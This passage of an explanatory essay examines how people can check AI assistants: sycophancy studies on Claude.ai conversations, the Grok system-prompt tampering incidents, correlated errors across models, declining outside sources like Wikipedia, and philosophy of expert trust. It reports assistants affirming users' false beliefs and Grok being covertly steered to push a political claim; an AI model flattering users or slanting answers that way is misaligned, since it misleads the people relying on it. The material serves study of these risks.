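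In the writing experiment, people were more likely to notice the assistant's slant when it disagreed with them. A flattering assistant hardly ever disagrees, so its users lose a signal that might lead them to check what it says.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for harm of this kind in real use. The researchers, two of the four from Anthropic, had Claude models rate 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025 for what they call disempowerment, which covers false beliefs about reality, moral judgements that don't reflect the user's own values, and actions that conflict with those values. They mainly measured the potential for disempowerment, because a transcript seldom shows what the user later believed or did.

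Severe potential to distort a user's view of reality appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. In some of these, the assistant agreed that a user was a prophet or the victim of organised surveillance. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with about 5% each for health and for society and culture, and below 1% for software development. Answers about relationships are also hard to check, because people can't look up whether, for example, their partner is selfish.

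The main cause was that AI assistants agreed with users; they rarely made things up outright. Users usually asked for confirmation of a belief, got it and built on it, and they seldom tested the belief against anything else.

Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Ratings were also above average when there were signs that the user had adopted a false belief, which appeared in 0.048% of the main sample. Most of these users continued to believe it. Users who sent messages the assistant had written for them and then regretted it gave low ratings, which is unsurprising because Sharma and colleagues identified those cases partly by the regret. Still, the two results together suggest that people complain about harm they notice but may give good ratings to conversations that harm them without their noticing.

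This matters because many companies train assistants partly on users' preferences. Sharma and colleagues tested a standard preference model, which predicts the answers people would prefer and helps to train the assistant. On prompts written to provoke disempowering answers, choosing the answers the model scored highest made disempowering ones neither much more nor much less common.

The rates are rough estimates. Over 95% of the model's ratings came within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels. Users who rate conversations may differ from those who don't, and the study covered only one company's assistant. It also did not measure how often anyone set out to manipulate a user.

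### How people caught Grok

The clearest public case of someone changing an assistant to push a view was easy to notice. On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. A question about a baseball player's salary could produce an answer about South African farmers. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, posted a photo from a dog show, asked Grok whether it was true, and got a reply about the genocide claims.

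The next day xAI, which runs Grok, said someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company promised round-the-clock monitoring and began publishing the instructions.

Users noticed the change to Grok because its answers were irrelevant to their questions, which they could see without knowing anything about South Africa. Grok's replies on X were also public, so people could see that others were getting similar answers. In private conversations, each user might have taken the problem for an isolated glitch.

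Suppose the change to Grok had applied only to questions about South Africa. People asking about baseball would have noticed nothing, and people asking about South Africa would have got an answer on the topic they raised. Grok could have described real murders of white farmers and left out that they make up a tiny share of the country's murders. Users who looked up the cases would have found that they had happened, and would have noticed the slant only if they knew what was missing or read another account.

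Something more like this had happened three months earlier, when someone at xAI instructed Grok to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk, the company's owner, or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Users discovered the instruction when Grok displayed it, and xAI said an employee had added it without approval. An answer that left out those sources wouldn't have looked strange by itself. If the company had trained the same preference into the model, users would have had no written instruction to find.

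These cases don't show how often companies steer their assistants. People know about them because somebody noticed, and a successful attempt would go unnoticed.

### Do dependent users notice less?

None of these experiments compared people who depend on an assistant with people who don't. The closest evidence comes from the Claude.ai conversations. The more a user seemed to rely on the assistant to get through daily life, the more often the conversation had potential for disempowerment and the more often that potential seemed to become real. In roughly a quarter of the conversations with moderate or severe reliance, the user had no working support from other people, either because they had nobody to turn to or because they had rejected support. Those users would have had few people to tell them the assistant was wrong.

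This is a correlation, and some of it may come from the method. The same model rated both reliance and disempowerment from the same transcript, and a user who asks what to do at every step could score highly on both. A crisis may also make people both more reliant and easier to mislead. The study measured what happened to users' beliefs and actions, not their ability to notice influence.

Dependence on an assistant could make manipulation easier or harder to notice. Someone who talks to Claude every day knows how it usually answers and might be the first to notice a sudden change. But that familiarity would not help if Claude's answers had been slanted from the start, or if the slant grew over several months. A person who also reads a newspaper could notice that it disagrees with the assistant, however slowly the assistant had changed.

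Repeated exposure may matter too. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether groups of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw a biased AI's answer. Over 300 rounds, they changed their answer about a third of the time when the AI disagreed with them, and working with it made their own judgements more biased. But the task lasted one experiment and had little in common with asking for advice.

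To test directly whether users notice manipulation, researchers could measure how many other sources people use on a subject, then give them an assistant with a hidden bias on it for several months. They would have to record who noticed the bias unprompted before asking anyone about it. They would also need a group with a neutral assistant, to learn how often people suspect bias that isn't there. This experiment would mean misleading people for months on subjects they care about, so researchers would probably have to stick to low-stakes choices, such as which novels to read.

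## Second opinions and the state of outside sources

Someone who doubts Claude's answer can put the same question to ChatGPT in seconds. Because a different company runs ChatGPT, deliberate steering by one company is less likely to affect both answers. Comparing answers is less effective at catching unintended errors, since both assistants can get the same question wrong.

### The chance that two assistants are both wrong

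Suppose a tenant asks two assistants how much notice a landlord must give, and both have the same error rate, e. If their errors are independent, the chance that both are wrong is e × e. If they fail on the same questions more often than they would by chance, their errors are correlated and the chance that both are wrong is higher. The correlation, ρ (rho), is 0 when one assistant's errors don't help predict the other's, and 1 when both fail on exactly the same questions.

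To work out the chance, score each assistant 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Each score has an average of e and a variance of e(1 − e), so the covariance of the two scores is ρe(1 − e). The chance that both score 1 is the product of the averages plus the covariance:

P(both wrong) = e² + ρe(1 − e)

The table uses an error rate of 5%. Its last column assumes that two wrong assistants always give the same wrong answer.

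| ρ | Both wrong | Second also wrong when the first is | Chance that an answer they agree on is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 5% | 0.3% |
| 0.3 | 1.7% | 34% | 1.8% |
| 0.6 | 3.1% | 62% | 3.2% |
| 1 | 5% | 100% | 5% |

If the correlation (ρ) between two assistants' errors is 0.6, the second correctly answers only 38% of the questions the first gets wrong, compared with 95% if their errors are independent.

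However, two wrong assistants don't always agree. If the law requires two months' notice and the assistants answer one month and three, the tenant can see that at least one is wrong. If two wrong assistants give the same answer 60% of the time and ρ is 0.6, an answer they agree on has about a 2% chance of being wrong. Agreement is still evidence that an answer is right, but much weaker evidence than it would be if the assistants' errors were independent.

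Disagreement between the assistants doesn't settle the question either. If they are equally accurate and only one is wrong, each is equally likely to be the wrong one. The tenant has to check something else, such as the tenancy law itself.

### How often models share mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models choose the same wrong answer, using the results of 71 models on 14,042 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice among the wrong options. In another set of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

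These percentages describe how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, whereas ρ concerns how often they are wrong on the same question. The percentages may be too high for everyday questions, because multiple-choice test writers include tempting wrong options. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, often an attractive one. When a tenant types an open question, two assistants have more ways to give different wrong answers.

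Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) estimate ρ for fairly recent models in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. They had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses in 400 pairs that already had a reference answer. Each model was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, with a plausible range from 0.42 to 0.68. On 300 pairs from a safety dataset, accuracy was only 71% and the correlation was 0.60. With only two options, models that are both wrong must give the same wrong answer.

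The three models together provided about as much independent information as 1.4 models would. Hossain and colleagues get this figure by dividing the number of models, 3, by 1 + 2 × 0.56. The figure describes how much evidence a unanimous vote adds and doesn't predict how often the vote will be right. A majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, barely better than a single model.

Small models that anyone can download shared far fewer errors with the leading models (a correlation of 0.07), which makes a weaker model a more independent second opinion. But the small models were right only about two thirds of the time, so most disagreements would come from their own mistakes, and a user would waste a lot of effort on false alarms.

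Other tests had similar results. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* found that a vote among 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best model alone got 90.5%. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.59 between different models' errors when 15 small models made rough numerical estimates. That correlation measures the size and direction of errors, not just whether answers were right or wrong, so it can't be used in the formula above. *The Future of Facts* (2026) found that, on all three of its datasets, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 agreed on wrong statements more often than chance would predict.

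*HalluScore*, the Arabic test of invented facts, gives a more encouraging result. GPT-5's errors overlapped least with those of other models, often by less than 35%, while the errors of two DeepSeek models overlapped by 65.8%. But GPT-5 also made fewer errors, which alone may explain the small overlap.

Some shared errors may be mistakes in the tests. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) describes a question that all four tested models answered with D, although the official answer is B. Either the models share a misconception or the official answer is wrong. Wrong official answers make the models' errors look more alike than they are. None of these studies measured ρ for ordinary questions put to assistants that can search the web, so a value of 0.6 is plausible but not established for those questions.

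### Why models make the same mistakes

Companies train their models on large parts of the public internet, so a myth that appears on thousands of websites can end up in every model. Models may also share components, such as their architecture. Kim and colleagues found that models with the same architecture, or from the same company, were more likely to give the same wrong answer.

Developers also train some models on other models' answers, which can pass on mistakes along with knowledge. These studies don't separate this cause from others, and outsiders often can't tell which models were trained this way. One of Google's models and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two.

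Some questions are harder than others, which is enough to produce correlated errors. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026), which tested how well models infer what their teammates are thinking, attributes most of the association to shared difficulty. When Hossain and colleagues adjusted for difficulty, the correlation among leading models hardly changed on their main dataset. But they measured difficulty by how the small models performed, and different questions may mislead strong models.

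Switching to another company's assistant may help less than people expect. In Hossain and colleagues' study, the average correlation was 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 between three versions of Gemini. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models had more similar errors, even after accounting for company and architecture. If that continues, e will fall as ρ rises. At an error rate of 5% and a ρ of 0.3, two assistants are both wrong on 1.7% of questions. At an error rate of 2% and a ρ of 0.6, they are both wrong on 1.2%. The user sees fewer errors in total, but the second assistant misses 61% of the first one's errors instead of 34%.

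### Asking one AI to check another's work

A user can paste the first assistant's answer into a second assistant and ask whether it is right, instead of repeating the question. But the second assistant may defer to the answer it reads.

Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, tested this kind of deference with models that looked for security flaws in computer code. The models also received notes that appeared to come from a static analyser, a program that inspects code without running it. Some notes contained false assurances that the code had a necessary safety check, and others contained false alarms that a check was missing. The models could test either claim by reading the code.

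False assurances reduced the share of real flaws that models detected by up to 19 percentage points. False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy, because the models looked for the supposedly missing check and found it. False assurances also swayed verdicts more than false alarms did in seven other models. This resembles automation bias in people, who also tend to overlook problems that an aid doesn't flag.

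Telling the models to be sceptical didn't reliably help. One model's accuracy under false assurances rose by 12 points when it checked each note against the code in a separate step and was then shown which notes had failed. The gain for a second model was smaller and could have been due to chance. Code review is a specialised task, and the notes came from a tool rather than a chatbot, but a confident answer about notice periods is also a kind of assurance.

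An AI checker can also approve an error because it would have made the same one. Kim and colleagues had models grade other models' answers. The graders consistently overrated models less accurate than themselves because they counted shared wrong answers as right.

### One assistant's error and many people's errors

People make mistakes too, often more than an assistant does. But different people tend to make different mistakes, which makes it easier for them to correct one another.

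Suppose eleven neighbours want to know how much notice their landlord must give. Each looks it up separately and has a 20% chance of getting it wrong. If their errors are independent, a majority of them will be wrong about 1.2% of the time. Now suppose they all ask the same assistant, which is wrong 5% of the time and gives everyone the same answer. Each neighbour is a quarter as likely to be wrong, but the majority is now wrong 5% of the time. When that happens, none of them has a different answer that might make the others check again.

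Scattered errors also cancel out in numerical estimates. If one person guesses 20 too high and another 15 too low, their average is off by only 2.5. If everybody is 10 too high because they used the same source, the average is still 10 too high.

People's errors are partly correlated because they read the same newspapers and believe the same myths. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) cites estimates of 0.1 to 0.3 for the correlation between human forecasters' errors. Spiro tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, such as whether an event would happen by a certain date, and found an average correlation of 0.77 between the models' errors.

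That comparison probably exaggerates how alike the models are. Spiro counted the gap between a forecast and what happened as error. If two excellent forecasters give an event a 70% chance and it doesn't happen, both have an error of 0.7, although neither made a mistake. Unpredictable events therefore raise the correlation between the errors of any well-informed forecasters. The human figures also come from another study, which may have used different questions.

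Spiro also looked for signs that the models' errors had spread to people. On 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT came out, the Metaculus crowd didn't detectably move towards the models' forecasts beyond what the eventual outcomes would explain. But some of the post-release forecasts were made as early as February 2023, when ChatGPT was about two months old. Metaculus also attracts skilled forecasters, and the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated.

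An assistant used by millions doesn't always give them all the same answer, as Full Fact found when it repeated its questions every day. Because of that variation, some errors reach only some users. When an error is shared, the company can correct it for everybody at once, but somebody has to notice it first, and for that people need sources outside the assistant.

### What has happened to Wikipedia

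Open Future's *Wikimedia, the commons, and the new AI knowledge loop* (2026) reports that human page views across all Wikipedias fell by 8% in 2025 and by an average of 11.7% in the first five months of 2026. May 2026 had the fewest views of any month since the current records began in 2015. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, attributes the decline to generative AI and social media, and especially to search engines that answer questions directly.

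The decline began before ChatGPT, however. In *Wikipedia at 25*, Henner (2026), a former chair of the foundation's board, dates its start to 2016. Henner reports that annual page views fell from 194 billion that year to 177 billion in 2025, while the number of internet users rose by 83%. New registrations fell from 317,000 a month to 202,000. Henner suspects that younger people have moved to social media and short fragments, and says that AI sped up the decline but did not cause it.

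Villa (2026), in *Wikipedia's traffic drop*, sampled 5,000 Wikipedia articles on core topics in eight languages and compared their views in the year to March 2026 with those in 2016–2019. Views fell by 26% overall. Articles on mathematics, physical sciences and technology lost between 43% and 85%, while biographies and geography lost less than 10% in half the languages. People may well ask a chatbot to explain a theorem instead of reading an encyclopaedia entry, which would fit this pattern. But English Wikipedia lost the least of the eight, although English speakers use chatbots heavily. Villa thinks AI is probably the biggest cause, but also names social media, apps and changes to Google's rankings.

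The best estimate of AI's own effect on website traffic covers only Google's summaries. Google made AI Overviews a standard part of search in the United States in May 2024 but had not done so in Germany or France by the end of that year. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) uses this difference to estimate the effect, comparing about 500,000 English Wikipedia articles with their German versions.

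| Average monthly visits from search engines, per article | December 2023 to April 2024 | May to December 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4,222 | 3,559 | −15.7% |
| German | 624 | 557 | −10.8% |

The German versions also lost visits, even though German readers didn't yet get the summaries by default, so the time of year and other causes common to both languages must explain much of the English fall. English articles kept 84.3% of their visits and German ones 89.2%, so English articles did about 5.5% worse than if they had followed the German trend. The comparison with French gives 4.8%. Attributing the whole 15.7% English drop to AI Overviews would make their effect look nearly three times as large as the German comparison suggests.

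The 5.5% figure understates the effect on people who saw the summaries, because only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States and Google didn't show a summary for every search. The comparison also can't measure the effect of chatbots, because Germans were using them too.

*Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (Lyu, Acemoglu and colleagues, 2025) compared Wikipedia articles that closely resembled what ChatGPT wrote on the same subject with articles that didn't. After ChatGPT launched, views and edits of popular, newly created articles fell more for those that resembled its output. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan describe the evidence on editing as weaker than the evidence on views.

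A fall in visits could gradually make Wikipedia a worse source for checking an assistant, though articles don't become less accurate just because fewer people read them. Henner explains that readers who notice an error sometimes correct it and go on to become editors, and that readers' donations pay for the site. Edits have risen by 37% since 2016, and Henner thinks the encyclopaedia has never been better, but fewer newcomers are becoming editors.

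*The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System* (2026) found that after ChatGPT's release, edits to the pages where English Wikipedia's editors set rules and organise the project fell by 22% relative to edits to articles. Edits to the discussion pages attached to individual articles rose slightly by the same measure. The timing alone doesn't show that ChatGPT caused the fall.

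### Stack Overflow and news sites

The evidence is clearer for Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions in public. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) cites a 25% decline in public knowledge sharing there after ChatGPT's release. That estimate comes from comparing Stack Overflow with similar forums where ChatGPT was less available or less useful, so a general loss of interest in such forums is unlikely to explain the decline. *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* (2026), which reviews this research, also finds a sharp fall on Stack Overflow and more mixed evidence for Wikipedia.

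A programmer who asks ChatGPT about an error message may get a better answer in less time. But on Stack Overflow, other programmers could have voted on an answer and pointed out its faults, and the page would have remained for anyone with the same problem. A private conversation leaves nothing for others to compare an assistant's answer with. People can still use existing pages to check answers about older software, so the loss matters most for new software that has barely been discussed in public.

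AI doesn't reduce activity on every forum. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan describe a study by Zhang and colleagues in which Reddit communities got more comments, from more people, after exposure to AI Overviews, Google's search summaries. The summaries often cite and link to Reddit, which may explain why it differs from forums that lost activity.

News sites have also lost visitors, but the causes are harder to separate. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) tracked visits to 30 large publishers. A modest decline began in early 2023, soon after ChatGPT came out, mostly among people who went straight to the publishers' sites. Visits from search engines stayed fairly steady until May 2024, when Google introduced AI Overviews, and then fell. Google also changed its ranking system that August, so AI Overviews may not account for the whole drop. The earlier decline could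 have had many causes, such as readers turning to social media or losing interest in the news.

Some websites have responded with paywalls or by blocking AI companies' automated visitors. Open Future notes that these barriers make it harder for Wikipedia's volunteers to cite those sites. An assistant that can't read a newspaper may also have to answer from a poorer source.

### When the source was written by AI

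An outside page can also contain an assistant's mistakes. Suppose a blogger had asked Claude about Illingworth's paper and published the invented finding that poetry boosts memory by 27%. Another assistant could then find the post and cite it. A careful reader who opened the link would see the figure and conclude that it was right, so the catch rate, d, would be zero for that error.

Circular sourcing existed before AI. Newspapers have copied mistakes from Wikipedia, and Wikipedia editors have then cited those newspapers as evidence for the mistakes. Assistants make circular sourcing easier because anyone can now use them to produce a plausible article in seconds, and because several assistants may find the same page when they search. Two assistants whose errors would otherwise be independent can then both repeat the errors on that page.

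*When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* reports that a growing share of the text in new Wikipedia articles is AI-generated. Researchers estimate this share with detection software, which sometimes mistakes human writing for AI writing and sometimes misses AI writing. The estimates also don't measure accuracy, since an editor may have used AI to write a good article and checked every sentence. The review adds that AI tools make complex tasks on Wikipedia easier but leave editors to evaluate and verify the results. If editors check those results no more often than other users check chatbots' answers, some AI errors will reach readers who consult Wikipedia to catch such errors.

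An assistant's mistake is unlikely to appear in the text of a law or a hospital's treatment guideline, and much more likely to appear in a recent page written to attract clicks. Open Future reports that low-quality AI pages are already making the web a worse place for Wikipedia's editors to find references.

### A model of knowledge collapse

Each person who asks an assistant instead of working something out may be better off, even if people collectively end up knowing less. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents a mathematical model of how this could happen.

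In the model, a good decision needs both general knowledge that is useful to everyone, such as how a disease works, and specific knowledge about one person's situation, such as a patient's symptoms. Specific knowledge is worthless without general knowledge; a doctor who doesn't understand diseases, for example, can't interpret symptoms. When people make an effort to learn about their own case, they also add a little to the general knowledge everyone shares. They ignore this benefit when they decide how much effort to make, because almost all of it goes to other people.

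AI enters the model as a source of specific advice. The more precise the advice, the less people gain from their own effort, so they make less of it. They also add less to general knowledge, which needs constant renewal because the world changes. If X is the precision of general knowledge, meaning 1 divided by the variance of its error, then

1/X(next period) = 1/(X + what people add) + change in the world

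For example, suppose X is 1 and change adds 0.2 to the variance each period. To keep X at 1, people have to add 0.25 to it. That raises X to 1.25 and lowers the variance to 0.8, and change then brings the variance back up to 1. If AI advice leads people to add only 0.1, X falls to about 0.90. General knowledge is now worse, which makes specific knowledge less useful and gives people even less reason to learn.

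Whether this spiral ends in collapse depends on how strongly people respond to a smaller reward for learning, which Acemoglu and colleagues call the elasticity of effort. An elasticity of 2 means people cut their effort by about 2% when the reward falls by 1%. The critical value in the model is 4.

The reason lies in what happens when little general knowledge, X, is left. The effort needed to maintain it is then proportional to X², so halving X cuts the required effort to a quarter. The reward for learning is proportional to the square root of X. If people's effort responds to that reward with an elasticity of 2, halving X halves their effort, which is more than enough to maintain what is left, and knowledge recovers. With an elasticity of 6, their effort falls to an eighth, which is too little, so knowledge continues to shrink towards zero.

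Above an elasticity of 4, a society that starts with plenty of general knowledge can keep it as long as AI advice isn't too precise. Past a certain precision, general knowledge collapses no matter how much the society started with. Below 4, general knowledge falls gradually as AI advice improves, and approaches zero as the advice becomes extremely precise. In both cases, improvements in AI can make people better off at first but eventually make them worse off. Better ways of pooling what people learn always help.

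Critics have focused on the elasticity. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* points out that nobody has measured it and that people have raised similar alarms about earlier technologies. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that everyone in the model is alike and that generations don't overlap. Real societies include people who enjoy learning whatever the reward, and older people who pass on what they know.

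But the elasticity only determines whether the decline is sudden. The decline itself depends on a different assumption, that new general knowledge comes from human effort and AI can't replace it. Acemoglu and colleagues relax this assumption in an extension where AI adds a fixed amount of new general knowledge each period. Knowledge then never falls to zero, though more precise advice still lowers it. They accept that AI can make real discoveries where a computer can verify the results, as in games and formal mathematical proofs. If AI's contribution grew as its advice improved, general knowledge could rise even while people learned less, but the extension doesn't cover that case.

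The model is purely theoretical, as Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge. Everyone in it knows exactly how reliable the AI is and gives its advice the right weight, so it doesn't describe people who accept false answers. If AI supplied all the general knowledge people needed, they could be very well informed and still have nothing independent to check its answers against. The fall in questions on Stack Overflow fits the first step of the model, in which people contribute less to a shared stock of knowledge, but it doesn't show that programmers collectively know less.

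*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models AI that learns from people's beliefs and then influences them. In the model, systems trained on local or specialised information reliably help people learn, but replacing several of them with one global system makes learning worse on at least one subject.

### How assistants can help people use outside sources

Assistants draw readers away from other sources, but they can also lead readers to them by searching the web and linking to what they find. Most users seldom follow the links, but those who do may reach documents they would never have found alone. For example, a tenant may not know which law covers notice periods. If an assistant names the law and links to the official text, the tenant can read the rule there. That check is independent because the assistant didn't write the law, but the assistant could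 still have picked the wrong law or left out a later change to it.

Assistants can also expose errors in outside sources. When four models all reject a test's official answer, someone should recheck it. The models may share an error, so their agreement doesn't prove the official answer wrong, but finding out whether they or the test are right takes little effort.

A majority vote among several assistants may also discard correct answers. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions about Colombian law, but the majority was right on only 84.3%. A lawyer who checked the statute whenever the models disagreed could catch many errors that the vote would have hidden.

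## When relying without checking is reasonable

People accepted things they couldn't check long before there were AI assistants. Few patients can test a diagnosis, and few passengers can inspect an aeroplane. Someone could argue that users of an accurate assistant should treat its answers in the same way:

1. The assistant is right more often than the user.
2. Checking takes time that the user could spend on something else.
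3. The user's own check would rarely improve the answer, and might replace a right answer with a wrong one.
4. The user should therefore accept the answer without checking it.

The claim that a check would rarely help is the easiest to dispute, because it depends on how people check. The claim is much stronger when a patient uses their own judgement to reject a dose that sounds too high than when they consult a better source, such as the leaflet in the packet.

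### Taking an expert's word

In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig gives a well-known defence of believing what one can't check. He starts from beliefs that most people hold without having the evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer. A person could perhaps collect the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but no one has time to do it for all of them.

Hardwig argues that a belief can be rational even if the person who holds it can't assess the evidence for it, and that "rationality sometimes consists in refusing to think for oneself". For example, if a patient has good reasons to think that her cardiologist has good reasons for a diagnosis, she is justified in believing it, even if she couldn't follow the evidence. Reading up on the condition and making her own diagnosis would be less rational, because she would be replacing a well-informed opinion with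 a poorly informed one.

Experts also rely on one another without checking. Hardwig describes a physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom wouldn't have known how their colleagues arrived at one of its numbers. A patient can ask other doctors whether her cardiologist is any good, but then she is relying on several experts instead of one.

Laypeople sometimes correct experts. *Epistemic interdependence or epistemic hierarchy* (2023) gives the example of ACT UP, an American group of AIDS activists, and argues that such groups can successfully challenge experts on highly technical subjects. It adds that this probably takes a lot of organisation and effort, and succeeds only within a narrow area. ACT UP's members learned a great deal of science first, so their success doesn't show that someone with a vague doubt should overrule a specialist.

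Hardwig argues that a chain of people taking one another's word is sound only if it ends with someone who has the evidence. This is hard to apply to AI assistants, because a user who reads only the answers can't tell whether anyone has the evidence for them. When an assistant accurately summarises a treatment guideline, the chain leads back to doctors who reviewed the trials. But nobody had evidence for Claude's claim to Illingworth that poetry boosts memory by 27%, because nobody had measured memory.

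People rely on thermometers because their readings are usually right, even though thermometers don't investigate anything. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) defines an expert mainly by results, as someone who has many more true beliefs about a subject than most people do and can use them to answer new questions correctly. Leaving aside whether a program has beliefs, an accurate assistant could meet a standard like this, but its users would still need some reason to think it was accurate.

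### Evidence a layperson can use

The philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a layperson can decide which of two disagreeing experts to trust. The table applies his five kinds of evidence to AI assistants.

| Evidence | Example with human experts | With an AI assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Their arguments | One expert answers every objection and the other doesn't | Weak, since assistants can argue fluently for wrong answers |
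| Agreement from other experts | Doctors who examine a patient separately reach the same diagnosis | Weaker than it looks, since assistants share errors |
| Other experts' assessments | A medical degree | Benchmarks and audits |
| Interests and biases | One side in court regularly hires the same witness | The company's products, advertisers and owners |
| Track record | A mechanic's repairs usually work | Past answers that users have been able to judge |

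Goldman allows that quick, smooth replies may suggest expertise, but warns that skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can give such replies too. AI assistants reply quickly and smoothly whether they are right or wrong.

Agreement counts as extra evidence, in Goldman's analysis, only if the second person is more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false. Suppose an assistant answers yes-or-no questions correctly 95% of the time. It is then 19 times as likely to say yes when the true answer is yes as when it is no (0.95 ÷ 0.05). To find the combined weight of two answers, multiply this ratio by the same ratio for the second person, given what the first has said:

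- A friend who repeats the assistant's answer 80% of the time, whether it is right or wrong, has a ratio of 0.8 ÷ 0.8, or 1. The total stays at 19.
- A friend who looks it up separately, and is right 80% of the time, has a ratio of 0.8 ÷ 0.2, or 4. The total rises to 76.

In *When experts disagree*, Coady replies that Goldman's principle isn't true in general and that the formal argument for it rests on an illegitimate assumption. The principle could fail, for example, if followers choose carefully whom to follow, because their choice is then some evidence that the leader deserves trust. ChatGPT's popularity is at best weak evidence of this kind, because people also choose it for speed and convenience.

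Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the best evidence a layperson can get. Laypeople can judge that record, Goldman argues, because some claims they can't assess at first become easy to judge later. Most people can't work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anybody there on the day will be able to tell. Likewise, someone who knows nothing about air conditioning can tell whether a repair has worked.

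An assistant builds a track record when users can see that its code runs or its recipes work. Users never get the same kind of proof about the causes of a war or whether a supplement prevented an illness. Companies also replace their models often, so part of any track record belongs to a model no longer in use.

### When the user and the assistant disagree

Suppose a user and an assistant separately answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions. The assistant is right 95% of the time and the user 70%, and their errors are independent.

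| | Assistant right | Assistant wrong |
|---|---|---|
| User right | 665 | 35 |
| User wrong | 285 | 15 |

The user and the assistant disagree on 320 questions, and the user is right on 35 of them, or about 11%. A user who always kept their own answer would get those 35 right but miss the other 285, making 300 errors in total instead of the 50 they would make by always accepting the assistant's answer.

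A user's disagreement is still a useful sign that the assistant may be wrong. The assistant is wrong on 5% of all the questions, but on 11% of those where the user disagrees and about 2% of those where the user agrees. A user who consulted a reliable outside source whenever they disagreed would look up fewer than a third of the answers and could find 35 of the assistant's 50 errors.

The tenant in the earlier cost-benefit example stopped checking when the assistant's error rate fell to 2%, because checking paid only above 2.5%. But if the tenant were right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions, the assistant would be wrong in about 4.5% of their disagreements, so those answers would still be worth checking. Checking only those would cut the tenant's average cost from £2 per answer to about £1.50.

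The benefit shrinks if the same questions mislead both the user and the assistant. If both were wrong on 30 questions instead of 15, the user would be right in only 7% of disagreements, and 4% of the answers they agreed on would be wrong. The user also has to form a view before reading the answer, because a fluent explanation may persuade them that they agreed all along. A sycophantic assistant can remove the disagreement altogether by picking up the user's opinion from the wording of the question and repeating it.

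It makes sense for people to override an assistant on questions they are more likely than it is to answer correctly. If Illingworth is right 99% of the time about the contents of Illingworth's own papers, and an assistant is right 95% of the time, Illingworth will be right in about 84% of their disagreements.

### Evidence that accepting answers can help

In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published two experiments with 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Each person described the theory and the evidence for it in their own words, and GPT-4 Turbo then tried to change their mind in a three-round conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the chatbot's claims and rated 127 true, one misleading and none false.

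These people ended up with more accurate beliefs because they let a chatbot influence them. It replied to the particular evidence they had given, and they could weigh its reasons, so they weren't simply deferring to it.

Microsoft's diagnosis study, published in *Science* in October 2026, supports the claim that AI can be right more often than well-informed people. Microsoft's MAI-DxO system uses several AI agents that work together like a panel of doctors. It starts with limited information about a simulated patient, then asks questions, orders tests and revises its diagnosis. The table shows the results reported in EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026).

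| Cases | MAI-DxO | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| 304 complex cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36% with textbooks and online references, 22% without |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

The doctors with references scored 14 points higher on the complex cases than those without, so looking things up probably helped. But they were still wrong in nearly two thirds of the cases. A doctor who rejected MAI-DxO's diagnosis in favour of the best one they could find in a textbook would usually have made a mistake.

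Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) points out that the doctors weren't specialists working together, as they might be on real cases this difficult. The study also didn't measure treatment or patients' health, although Microsoft plans a study with real patients at a Boston hospital. Another study, in *Science*, included real emergency cases, and OpenAI's o1 model outperformed doctors on those too. epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) nevertheless recommends using such models to assist doctors until trials have tested them in practice.

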